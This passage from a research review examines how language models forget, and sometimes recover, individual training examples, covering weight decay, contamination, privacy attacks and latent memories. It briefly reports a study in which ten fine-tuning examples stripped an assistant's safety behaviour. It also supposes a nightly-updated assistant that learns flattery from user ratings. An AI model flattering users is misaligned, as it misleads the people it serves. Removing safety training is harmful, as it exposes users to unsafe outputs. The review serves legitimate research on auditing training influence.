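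They found the same pattern when they continued training a trained model with 3.9 billion parameters for another 18 billion tokens. Maths-heavy text helped more halfway through than at the end, where the learning rate approached zero. They offer a similar explanation for a result from Llama 3, whose makers tried finishing training on maths problems. This helped the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion, whose last 40 million tokens amounted to about three steps at a learning rate below 0.000001. The larger model may also have had less to gain from those problems. An auditor whose window of recent examples falls in a period of very low learning rate could find almost no influence there, even if older examples had a large effect.

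### Repeated benchmark questions in a stream of new data

The calculation so far concerns parameters, but Bordt and colleagues measured behaviour in a study of data contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data. They added multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks to the training text, with 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies of each, and held back another 10,000 questions. The advantage from training on the questions is the model's accuracy on the added ones minus its accuracy on the held-back ones. Because this is an average over thousands of questions, it can't measure how long the effect of any particular question lasts.

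Their method requires that training on one question not affect the model's answers to others. The benchmarks contained many near-copies of questions, which they filtered out before training. As a check, they compared a clean model with a heavily contaminated one, which scored over 97% on questions it had trained on. On held-back questions, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The experiments therefore measure how training on a text affects the model's handling of that same text, and by design exclude almost all other effects.

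The size of the advantage depended on model size and the amount of training data. Among models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Bordt and colleagues measure training length in Chinchilla units of 20 tokens per parameter. In the smallest model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points after two units and no detectable advantage after 15. Many current models are trained for more than ten units.

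In those runs the copies were scattered throughout training, so a longer run also diluted them. To isolate fading, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies between the first and second units of a 15-unit run of the smallest model. After one further unit of clean text, about 2.5 billion tokens, all four groups of questions still had an advantage. After five further units, even 144 copies made no detectable difference to accuracy.

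An advantage of one or two points could have remained after five units without being detected. Bordt and colleagues left out a single-copy condition because its effect was often only that large, which was just within their confidence intervals.

This result depended on the new text. When Bordt and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage fell at first but then levelled off above zero. The formula for cumulative weight decay doesn't include the data, so with the same settings it predicts the same fading for new and repeated text. Curvature is a more likely explanation, since training on a small set of texts repeatedly affects the same directions in weight space and leaves many others alone. Bordt and colleagues think repetition also explains why some earlier studies, which trained for many passes on one dataset, found that forgetting levelled off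 or that models never forgot some examples.

Bordt and colleagues also grouped questions by the average position of their copies in the run. As expected, questions from early in training had the smallest advantage, but those with an average position in the middle had the largest. They interpret this as an effect of spaced repetition, because evenly spread copies have an average position near the middle. Copies bunched in the middle would have the same average, so the grouping is only indirect evidence of a spacing effect. If the learning rate was falling, the last copies would also have produced smaller updates.

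For a larger test, they resumed training from intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B and used the original runs as the clean comparison. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 17 points. After they continued for 13% of the remaining training time, the gain was no longer significant on two benchmarks and had fallen to about 2 points on the other two. OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget the same amount, which matches the ratio of their parameter counts. Cumulative weight decay has no term for model size, so it doesn't predict this difference by itself.

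Later work extends the pattern to other texts and tasks. *Hubble* (2025) found that models began to forget Wikipedia passages and paraphrases that had been inserted 256 times each after the insertions stopped. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that longer training on fresh text weakened the effect of leaked maths problems that require written solutions. The benefit of the leak was as narrow as in the multiple-choice experiments, and it vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

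### How much of the forgetting weight decay explains

Bordt and colleagues took the small contaminated model from the end of its second unit and continued training with four values of λ, keeping everything else the same. Higher values made it forget faster. Their plots cover 120 steps at the strongest setting and 62,500 at λ = 0.1. In all four runs, the advantage of the questions with 144 copies fell faster than cumulative weight decay.

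However, the model forgot most of what it had gained even without weight decay (λ = 0), when every update keeps its full weight in the sum. Forgetting was somewhat slower, and the questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage after five units of clean text. Later gradients therefore cause much of the forgetting, and weight decay speeds it up.

The ordinary run with λ = 0.1 also supports this. Even the starting parameters still had a weight well above zero at the end of its 15 units, so later updates kept more. The contaminated questions had stopped making a detectable difference long before then, although their updates were still part of the parameters.

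Weight decay plays a larger role in the 600 curves that Bergsma and colleagues collected from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They express its time scale as a fraction of the whole run, 1/(ηλT). For a given learning-rate schedule, runs with the same fraction had very similar patterns of retention, whether they differed in learning rate, batch size or λ. Large changes to AdamW's running averages made little difference.

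Even so, an update's weight in the sum overstated how well the model retained early batches. To match the curves, Bergsma and colleagues took the square root of the weight and multiplied it by a power of the fraction of training completed when the model saw the batch. They attribute the need for this correction to drift, in which later training moves the model to a region where the old update no longer has the same effect. In two runs of the largest model, the updates had identical weights in the sum, but one run started from scratch and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. Their retention curves differed, as the correction predicted. The learning rates and λ therefore don't fully determine retention.

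Weight decay also changes how a model learns from later data. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with λ above the default generally performed better after fine-tuning, sometimes even when they had performed worse before it. Raising λ to make old feedback fade sooner might also strengthen the effect of new feedback.

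### Estimates for large models

Repeating the contamination experiment on the largest models would require far too much computation, so Bordt and colleagues instead calculate cumulative weight decay, which requires almost none. They assume, from their small experiments, that forgetting is at least as fast as this decay. For OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training have a weight close to zero by the end. The same is true of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, if it was trained with λ = 0.1, as they had to assume. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

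Bordt and colleagues call this analysis heuristic and acknowledge that data from an early step still affect the final model through the path that training took, even after the update itself has faded. The weighted sum leaves out this effect because it treats ĝₜ as given, although every later gradient depends on the parameters that earlier updates produced.

The assistant's pretraining shows how large this gap can be. The starting parameters θ₀ shrink at the same rate as every other term in the sum. At the settings in the table's first row, only 1% of them would remain after a little over four years of nightly updates, but the assistant would still write fluent English. As shrinkage began to damage its replies, the loss would rise and new gradients would repair whatever was needed to fit the nightly data. Those repairs would appear in the sum as recent updates. An assistant that started from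 random numbers and trained on the same nightly batches would be far worse, so pretraining would still have a very large influence.

An effect that no test detects may still be in the model. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models on five copies of maths and coding test questions, then on 23 billion tokens of clean text. The advantage from having seen the questions shrank almost to nothing during the clean training, then returned after further training on clean problems of the same kind, reaching as much as 4 points. Weight decay could have removed very little during the clean stretch, which lasted fewer than 6,000 steps. Even at the table's highest learning rate, 84% of an update would remain after that stretch, and their rate was lower. Their error bars don't cover variation between training runs, so the size of the return is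 uncertain.

Bordt and colleagues suggest that it makes no sense to attribute a model's behaviour to individual examples once the model forgets them. Their evidence supports this for the effect of training on a benchmark question on the model's answer to that same question, and they caution that forgetting might differ for random strings or other uniquely identifiable text. Flattery in the nightly assistant would instead show in replies to prompts that no user had rated. The ratings behind it would also resemble one another, whereas Bordt and colleagues removed near-copies so that training on one question would not change the answer to another.

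## Measured forgetting of single examples and facts

Bordt and colleagues averaged over thousands of leaked questions, but other researchers have followed individual training examples, or small sets inserted for the purpose, and measured what remained of them as training continued. Most of the experiments from before 2025 used small models and compared a model with its own earlier state. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to ground truth because each also has a matching run without the inserted text. In nearly all of this work, the direct trace of an example fades quickly at first and then more slowly, but it is much less clear whether it ever reaches zero.

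### Images that a classifier never forgets

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* reports on image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same pictures. Each time a picture came up in a batch, the researchers checked whether the network had gone from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it since its last appearance, which they called a forgetting event. Across five runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset stayed correct from the moment the network first learned them, as did 31.3% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. When the researchers gave a fifth of the photographs wrong labels, the mislabelled ones were forgotten most often, and all of them were forgotten at least once.

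The researchers also removed a large share of the least-forgotten pictures and trained again, and accuracy on new pictures hardly fell. The network's general performance therefore depended least on the pictures it remembered best, presumably because it could learn the same thing from many others. For example, a photograph of a plane against a clear sky is easy to remember, but a network trained without it would probably classify it correctly anyway.

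Each picture came back on every pass, so these counts cover only short gaps between uses of an example. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) covers longer gaps, using a network that learns one half of a dataset and then trains only on the other half. For each first-half example, the paper records the pass after which the network never gets that example right again. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and examples that seemed merely rare more slowly. Later data contradict a wrong label but may contain little that bears on a rare case.

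### Planted examples and privacy attacks

In 2022 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues added a few examples to the training data of one of two otherwise similar models. They then continued training both models on ordinary data alone and, at intervals, used a privacy attack to try to tell them apart. They counted a fall in the attack's success rate as forgetting.

The image model, a standard photograph classifier called ResNet-50, was trained for 90 passes of about 5,000 steps each. At pass 50, it was trained on one batch containing ten copies of each planted example. The attack's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, took ten more passes to fall to roughly 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

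For speech recognition, the researchers planted made-up utterances in the training data, repeated 20 times, and removed them after 50,000 steps. The attacker ranked every utterance the researchers might have planted by the model's loss on it. "Exposure" rises by one each time the true utterance's position in that ranking halves. In the first 10,000 steps after the removal, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which made the utterances about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was close to 2, only slightly above the level for utterances the model was not trained on.

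The language model had 110 million parameters and made one pass through a large collection of web text. Strings of random tokens, each repeated up to 100 times, reached an exposure of about 2, then fell back to 1, the level expected from guessing, within 10,000 steps. The model barely memorized the strings, so this is a weak test of how long memorization lasts.

Repeated examples took much longer to forget. With ten copies, the attack on the image model took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70% precision, while with one copy it was already below that level 200 steps after planting. Hard examples, which a fully trained model gets badly wrong if it hasn't seen them, also took longer to forget than easy ones.

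This is compatible with the finding that mislabelled pictures are forgotten first, because the two tests measure different things. Under the accuracy test, a mislabelled picture counts as forgotten as soon as the network goes back to predicting the true label. The attack tests for any remaining difference from a model that never saw the example, and an odd example can leave such a difference in directions that ordinary data rarely affect.

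The attack's results partly reflect how much the attacker knows. Jagielski and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the whole training set and the order of the batches. This attacker can rerun the training with and without the planted example and see which result matches the real model. On a small classifier of clothing images, this worked almost perfectly even after dozens of further passes, while an attacker without that knowledge did steadily worse.

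They also proved a limit for a simple learner that estimates the average of random data. If two runs start with opposite examples, v and −v, and then draw fresh data for k steps, the difference between the distributions of their results is at most

(2α/k) vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance of the data and α is the order of the Rényi divergence, the measure of difference used. The limit halves whenever the number of steps doubles, and it is higher for an unusual v. It is an upper limit, so the actual fading could be much faster.

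An auditor with complete logs has the same information as the attacker who knows everything, so a privacy attack can fail even though the example still influences the model. A successful attack doesn't prove that the example still affects the model's behaviour, because a tiny difference in the parameters is enough to identify the run.

Even the ordinary attacker keeps succeeding in one case that Jagielski and colleagues constructed. They ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters, on data in three clumps but allowed it only two clusters, so it had to merge the middle clump with one of its neighbours. A single outlying point from the middle clump decided which neighbour. Later data didn't reverse the choice, because the loss has several low points and more data of the same kind doesn't move the algorithm from one to another. The attack on that point remained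 97% accurate. Permanent influence is therefore possible under a non-convex loss, but this case doesn't show that it is common in language models, and the language models in the experiments above did forget what the researchers had planted.

### A floor that may not be memory

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, reported that language models' accuracy on a batch they had trained on once dropped quickly and then levelled off. They took a model partway through training on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 and trained it once on a "special batch" consisting of the entire validation set. Then they resumed training on the usual articles and tracked how many of the special batch's tokens the model still predicted correctly. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point per pass over the first three passes, and by no more than about a tenth of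 a point per pass over the last three.

The floor rose with model size, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Repeating the special batch several times before moving on raised the floor by about one percentage point, but spacing out the repetitions made almost no difference. Introducing the special batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass also made little difference.

The floor is a raw accuracy. A model that had never trained on the special batch would also predict many of its tokens, because the batch came from the same dataset as the training articles, and a larger model would predict more of them. Some of the floor, and some of its rise with model size, must therefore come from a general ability to predict Wikipedia text. The batch's influence would be only the difference in accuracy from a run without it. The effect of repetition is better evidence that the model retained something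 specific to the batch, because it compares models of the same size, but the effect is small.

The floor also depends on what one measures. Tirumala and colleagues note that perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the text, often kept rising while accuracy on the special batch levelled off. The model's top choice stayed the same, but its confidence fell. A plot of the loss would not have shown a floor in those runs.

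Finally, these models made many passes over about 100 million tokens. Bordt and colleagues later also found a floor when they repeated a dataset of that size, but detected none when the text was always new. The nightly assistant's stream of new conversations is more like the second case, although users ask for many of the same things.

### Invented facts in a pretraining stream

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used larger models and much finer timing. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints, and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

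After each appearance they measured the model's log probability for the end of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that required combining several facts. The probability jumped within a few dozen steps of each appearance and then sank until the next one. If the passage returned soon enough, the gains accumulated. Chang and colleagues express what is left as a share R of the total gain at its last peak, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since:

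R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore lost as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. It gained more at first from exact copies than from paraphrases, but it usually lost a larger fraction of the gain from exact copies for the same increase in age. In the checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, the constant a for copied sentences was 0.25 after exact repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. By the end of the 2,000-step experiment, the remaining gains from exact copies and paraphrases were similar.

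Repetition thus seems to slow forgetting in the privacy experiments and speed it up here, but the experiments made different comparisons. Jagielski and colleagues compared many copies with few and measured how long the trace stayed above a given level, which favored traces that started larger. Chang and colleagues compared ten identical copies with ten paraphrases and measured what fraction of the trace disappeared. Ten users who paste the same complaint may therefore change the assistant more than ten who put it in their own words, without the change lasting longer.

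Batch size also affected the rate of forgetting. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each appearance had a stronger immediate effect but faded faster, and complete forgetting was projected to come dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens. This is partly because the smaller batches fit sixteen times as many updates into the same number of tokens. A low learning rate slowed forgetting.

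Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from the straight line: if a fact appears so rarely that each gain vanishes before the next, the model can never accumulate enough to state it. This would explain why language models are poor at obscure facts, but it depends on the line continuing down to zero. They call the relationship a power law, but a true power law flattens as it falls and never reaches zero, so some of each gain would remain when the fact next appeared. They also use the model's state before the first appearance as the baseline, with no parallel run to show how the probability of these sentences would have changed without the passages.

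Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the cause of the fading in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They broke down the Pythia models' loss on memorized sequences by training step and by parameter. They found that gradients from other training data work against the memorization of sequences that models learn through repetition, and they suggest that this is why such sequences need so many copies. Rare sequences that the models also memorized did not show this conflict. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting.

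### Paired runs with and without one passage

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran the comparison that attribution methods only estimate. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters each, from scratch for 9,536 steps. At step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage in 24 of the models. Eight models saw a passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the rest of the training data, eight saw one about an invented Gizmo Harrington, and eight saw random keyboard characters. The remaining eight kept the original row. Each group used the same eight random seeds, and models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement.

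The passages sat inside a longer stretch of filler that was the same in every replaced row. To isolate the effect of the passage, Speck and Shepard compared the model trained on the Harrington passage with the one trained on the Nicol passage, measuring the loss of both on each text. Fifty steps later, training on a passage had lowered a model's loss on it by 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol, with a reduction in all eight seeds. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss, and a reduction of 0.04 nats makes each token about 4% more probable.) At the final step, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero.

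It is harder to say how much of the effect had gone. For Harrington, the final test could reliably detect only an effect of 0.025 nats or more, nearly two-thirds of the early effect. It therefore shows that the effect shrank, but a third of it could easily have remained. For Nicol, the threshold was 0.079 nats, well above the early effect, so the final test could have missed an effect that had not faded at all. The researchers also added this measure as an exploratory part of a study they had preregistered for other purposes, and it covers only two ages, 50 and about 9,300 steps.

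The distance between the parameters of an altered model and its unaltered twin, by contrast, grew from 1.4 at step 249 to 237 at the end, about 44% of the distance between models that started from different seeds. The random characters produced nearly the same distance as the two passages. Overall performance on new text nevertheless remained almost the same. Using parameter distance to measure influence would therefore suggest that a paragraph from the start of training mattered more as training continued, and that its wording made no difference.

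The twins' losses on the ordinary batches that followed also diverged unevenly. The average difference fell by about a factor of ten in the first ten steps, and the disturbance appeared to be over at step 210, but by around step 300 the difference had grown more than a hundredfold. It then declined slowly over the rest of training.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* covers more ages with a larger model, but it inserts thousands of documents together. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which took 23,852 updates. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, had already released a run with the same data order and none of the insertions. The researchers could therefore measure how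 much more the model improved over that run on an inserted document than on its partner.

Documents inserted once kept 68% of their peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after about 5,000, and 19% after about 14,000. These shares are upper limits because the first checkpoint after an insertion came nearly 500 updates later on average and so missed the true peak. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from one to 32. After the official post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect at the end of pretraining remained. However, the documents that showed the effect had partly changed, since the effects for individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32.

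The comparison within pairs excludes, by design, what the inserted papers jointly taught the model about scientific papers in general. Most of the insertions were scientific papers, and in the run with insertions, papers that neither run had trained on became more probable by 0.042 nats per token. Training on a particular paper made that paper more probable by a further 0.023 nats per token. The decay figures describe only this smaller, document-specific effect. Flattery learned from many ratings would be more like the larger, general effect.

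### Exponential, power law or floor

An exponential curve loses the same fraction with every step, while a power law loses the same fraction each time the age doubles, so it falls more and more slowly. Adding a floor to either means that some of the influence is permanent. The three shapes can be nearly identical over the ages an experiment covers and still differ greatly for examples from two years ago.

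Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, tested the first two shapes against each other on whole tasks. A small network learned to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured objects, such as whether one of them was red. At each stage the researchers made a copy of the network, trained it only on the newest question and watched its accuracy on the old ones sink. They fitted two curves for the remaining memory m after t batches:

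exponential: m = α e^(−βt)

power law: m = α(1 + γt)^(−β)

The power law fitted the first half of the data much better than the exponential did, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198. The exponential did better on the second half, which neither curve had been fitted to, with an error of 0.0192 against 0.0232, so Davidson and Mozer adopted it.

The exponential predicted better than the power law in only 24 of 45 cases, and its typical error was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The power law has an extra parameter, γ, which helps it fit the early data but can make its later predictions worse. The curve that best fits the recorded data is evidently not always the best predictor at greater ages. The clearer result was that the network forgot a question more slowly the more often it had practised it.

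The OLMo 2 figures show the same difficulty on a modern language model. If we place each average at the middle of its range, a plain exponential through the first two predicts about 9% for the third, half of what the researchers measured. Three other curves fit well, and the last row of the table extends them to 73,000 steps, the age of the nightly assistant's first ratings.

| Steps since training on the document (t) | Measured | Power law, 1/(1 + t/3,200) | Exponential with a floor, 16% + 74% × e^(−t/4,300) | Straight line against log t |
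|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| 14,000 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| 73,000 | – | 4% | 16% | 0% |

Three averages can't rule out many curves, and more points between 1,500 and 14,000 steps would be of limited help because the curves stay close together over that range. They separate at greater ages, where the effect is smallest and noise matters most. In the single-passage experiment, even the better of the two final tests could not have distinguished a remaining 16% of the early effect from zero.

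We also have no strong reason to expect one simple curve, since an example's effect fades at different rates in different directions. If half of an effect decays with a time constant of 500 steps and the other half with one of 200,000, about 49% is left after 5,000 steps and 48% after 10,000. The effect seems to have leveled off, yet less than 1% is left after a million steps. Averaging over many examples mixes more rates, and a mixture of exponentials can easily look like a power law.

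Changes in the learning rate also make the shape of forgetting hard to identify. In the OLMo 2 run, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so forgetting had to slow towards the end whatever its natural shape. A real floor, a slow exponential and a shrinking learning rate would all produce the same flat tail. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to hold the learning rate constant, train a matching run without the examples, and follow both runs over ages that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Chang and colleagues followed their facts for at most 2,000 steps and the OLMo 2 run lasted fewer than 24,000 steps, while the assistant takes 73,000 in two years.

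## Forgotten material that can return

A model can lose access to something it learned while the information stays in its parameters, and later training can restore that access. An old example could therefore regain its influence even if an exact measurement today showed none. The curves fitted to the OLMo 2 figures don't allow for this, because they all assume that an effect only shrinks. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, however, the benefit of leaked test questions apparently came back.

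Suppose a model learned a fact from an old example. Its log-odds for the correct answer are 3, and they would be −2 if it had never seen the example. New training then makes a different kind of answer more likely everywhere, which lowers both numbers by 5, to −2 and −7. The model now answers wrongly with or without the example, so the example no longer affects accuracy. It still raises the log-odds by 5, and it will affect accuracy again if the shift is reversed.

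### Savings and the control they need

Psychologists test for hidden memories by teaching the material again. If someone relearns it with less effort than it took the first time, the difference is called savings, which Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. The same test works on a neural network, with effort measured in training steps.

Davidson and Mozer found that each time a question about coloured objects came back, their network needed less retraining to reach the required accuracy. The amount of retraining fell roughly as a power law in the number of returns. Some of these savings could be general skill at questions of this kind, because from the third question on, the network also learned new questions faster the more it had already learned. To separate general skill from retained memory of an item, an experiment needs a control model that has had the same practice but has never seen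 that item.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) built such a control for single facts. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, learned the correct answer to a question about an invented entity. In the control run, it trained on the same names, answers and phrasings equally often, but never on the entity together with its answer. In a third run, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three models then trained on the same stream of new facts. At step 100, when forgetting was greatest, Zhou retaught each of 192 facts separately, with a fresh optimizer each time.

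The log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.177 nats more in the model that had once learned it than in the control, averaged over checks during the first 16 updates. The advantage appeared in all three random seeds. The model that had learned a wrong answer did no better than the control, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the result. From a rougher comparison, Zhou estimates that earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed to restore a fact by about 18%.

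The forgetting was only partial: before relearning began, the model that had learned the facts was still about 0.4 nats ahead of the control. Its relearning advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start, though the adjustment may extrapolate beyond the facts Zhou measured. Zhou also tried to remove the head start by training, but the only recipe that nearly worked ruined the model's ability to predict text.

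*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found much greater forgetting in speech-recognition models whose training imitated the experience of children adopted into a country with another language. The researchers trained a model on German, for example, and then switched it abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting the next fragment of a German transcript had dropped to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the input was shuffled. The test connected the part of the model that processes sound, which had kept changing, to the original part that produced German text. The drop therefore shows a loss of access, because the original text-producing part could no longer use the signal from the changed sound-processing part.

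Models with this history relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it. They also relearned it faster than control models that had started with a related language, so early practice with similar sounds does not fully explain the advantage. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced those layers with layers from a model without the early exposure, a significant part of the advantage disappeared.

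### Knowledge hidden by a change of task

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's knowledge from its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. Spurious forgetting is a drop in performance that occurs when the model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

Researchers trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model had lost the knowledge itself, the researchers retrained saved copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. This test was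 stricter because it required the whole answer, yet copies saved during those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the new training scored 96%.

Ruling out general skill here doesn't require a separate control model, because a model can't learn one invented person's birthday by practicing on another's. The safety experiment in the same paper is less conclusive. Training on ten examples that recast LLaMa-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. A model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the original training survived.

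Zheng and colleagues needed some old or similar data to restore most of the performance in those experiments. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on new facts alone first hides old facts and then partly restores them. This study also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two sets. The model learned about one group of people with answers from the first set and another group with answers from the second. It then trained only on new people with answers from the second set. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

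To explain this, they split the change in the model's raw scores for the possible answers, called logits, into two parts. For an old fact a at time t,

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

where c(t) is the average change over all old facts about the same attribute and vₐ(t) is the rest, which is specific to that fact. When they subtracted c(t), the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Early in the new training, every new fact pushes the model towards the second set of answers, and the push moves the old facts too, because the model represents all of these questions in similar ways.

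The recovery depends on normalization, a step inside the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the differences between one fact and another. This doesn't harm the new facts while the model still gets them wrong, but once it has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them. Training then reduces the shift, which makes the old facts readable again.

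Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B when they trained it on facts about invented people and tracked real-world facts it already knew. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers instead, the old facts never came back on their own. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift remained useful in that case, since the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of that forgetting was therefore also a loss of access, though continued training alone would not have shown this.

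### Text that a model reproduces only later

A model can also recover single passages. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied complex passages that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had met only once in training. At successive checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original. The count rose and fell for individual passages, but the average showed no clear trend. Some passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 came within 10 edits of the original during the next 10,000 steps, although they were not repeated in training. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

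They then tried to recover the passages from the earlier checkpoint. They added a little random noise to every weight, repeated this 200 times, and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered latent memories, but not passages the model had seen and never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not recover the latent memories. However, the latent passages could be identified by their loss, which was much lower than on the other passages even while the model failed to reproduce them.

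The unseen passages are a useful but imperfect control. Duan and colleagues selected the latent passages because the model later came close to reproducing them, but did not select the unseen passages that way. Two of the examples they print are an automatic chat-room message and a website disclaimer, which a model could partly reconstruct from similar texts. They removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but looser variants could remain. Training a second model without the latent passages would show how much of the recovery depended on the first model having seen them.

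In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) identified what triggers the delay for email addresses. They inserted real addresses, once each, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. After every tenth of the training, they prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and recorded which of the addresses it had trained on it produced. Some addresses were missing from the output at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them and appeared only at a later one. This "assisted memorization" accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments.

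Whether these addresses became extractable depended on the text the model trained on after first seeing them. For four of the addresses, the researchers reran the training between the point where the model first saw the address and the point where it became extractable, seven times each with different text. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the reruns. The researchers also retrained models after removing later text that overlapped with the names in the addresses, and 167 of the 177 addresses that had appeared late no longer did. Training on one person's address could thus expose the address of someone else with the same name.

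This shows that the later text was necessary, but not whether the original address was, because the experiment left it in the data. After enough training on similar addresses, a model might compose some addresses it has never seen. If the original was necessary too, it had no influence on extraction until the model trained on the later text, and then extraction depended on it. An auditor who could remove only recent data would trace the leak to the later text alone. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy audits cover the whole training history, not just the latest stage.

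### The order of learning in a model's activations

A model can also retain information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in memory*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on questions about a different set of famous people under made-up names. They then asked the final model a new question about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The average activations for the six stages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

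A linear classifier could tell names from the first and last stages apart with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been fitted on. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, where information about the original order was of no use. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a control model trained on the mixed data from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The researchers had switched weight decay off, which may have helped the signal last.

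A set's position on the line mostly reflects when the model last trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the most recent end. Individual training questions left a far weaker trace. When both stages covered the same people and only the questions differed, the classifier reached about 60%, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

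A readable trace doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model to report the training stage of a new name with about 80% accuracy, but they don't claim that it normally uses this information. Still, the finding shows that tests of a model's answers can miss lasting differences between training histories.

### When earlier data come back

An assistant's data often follow a cycle, such as office work on weekdays and poems at weekends. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case by training Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in the same order five times, with ten gradient steps on each article. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until the model reached about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what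 it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery.

When the other articles were shuffled in each round, the loss on the first one kept rising until that article came up again. The shuffled model had trained just as much on the same articles, so general improvement at reading news can't explain the recovery. The recovery probably happens because the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so training on one also helps with the next. The weights moved in a slowly tightening spiral, passing near their earlier position once per round.

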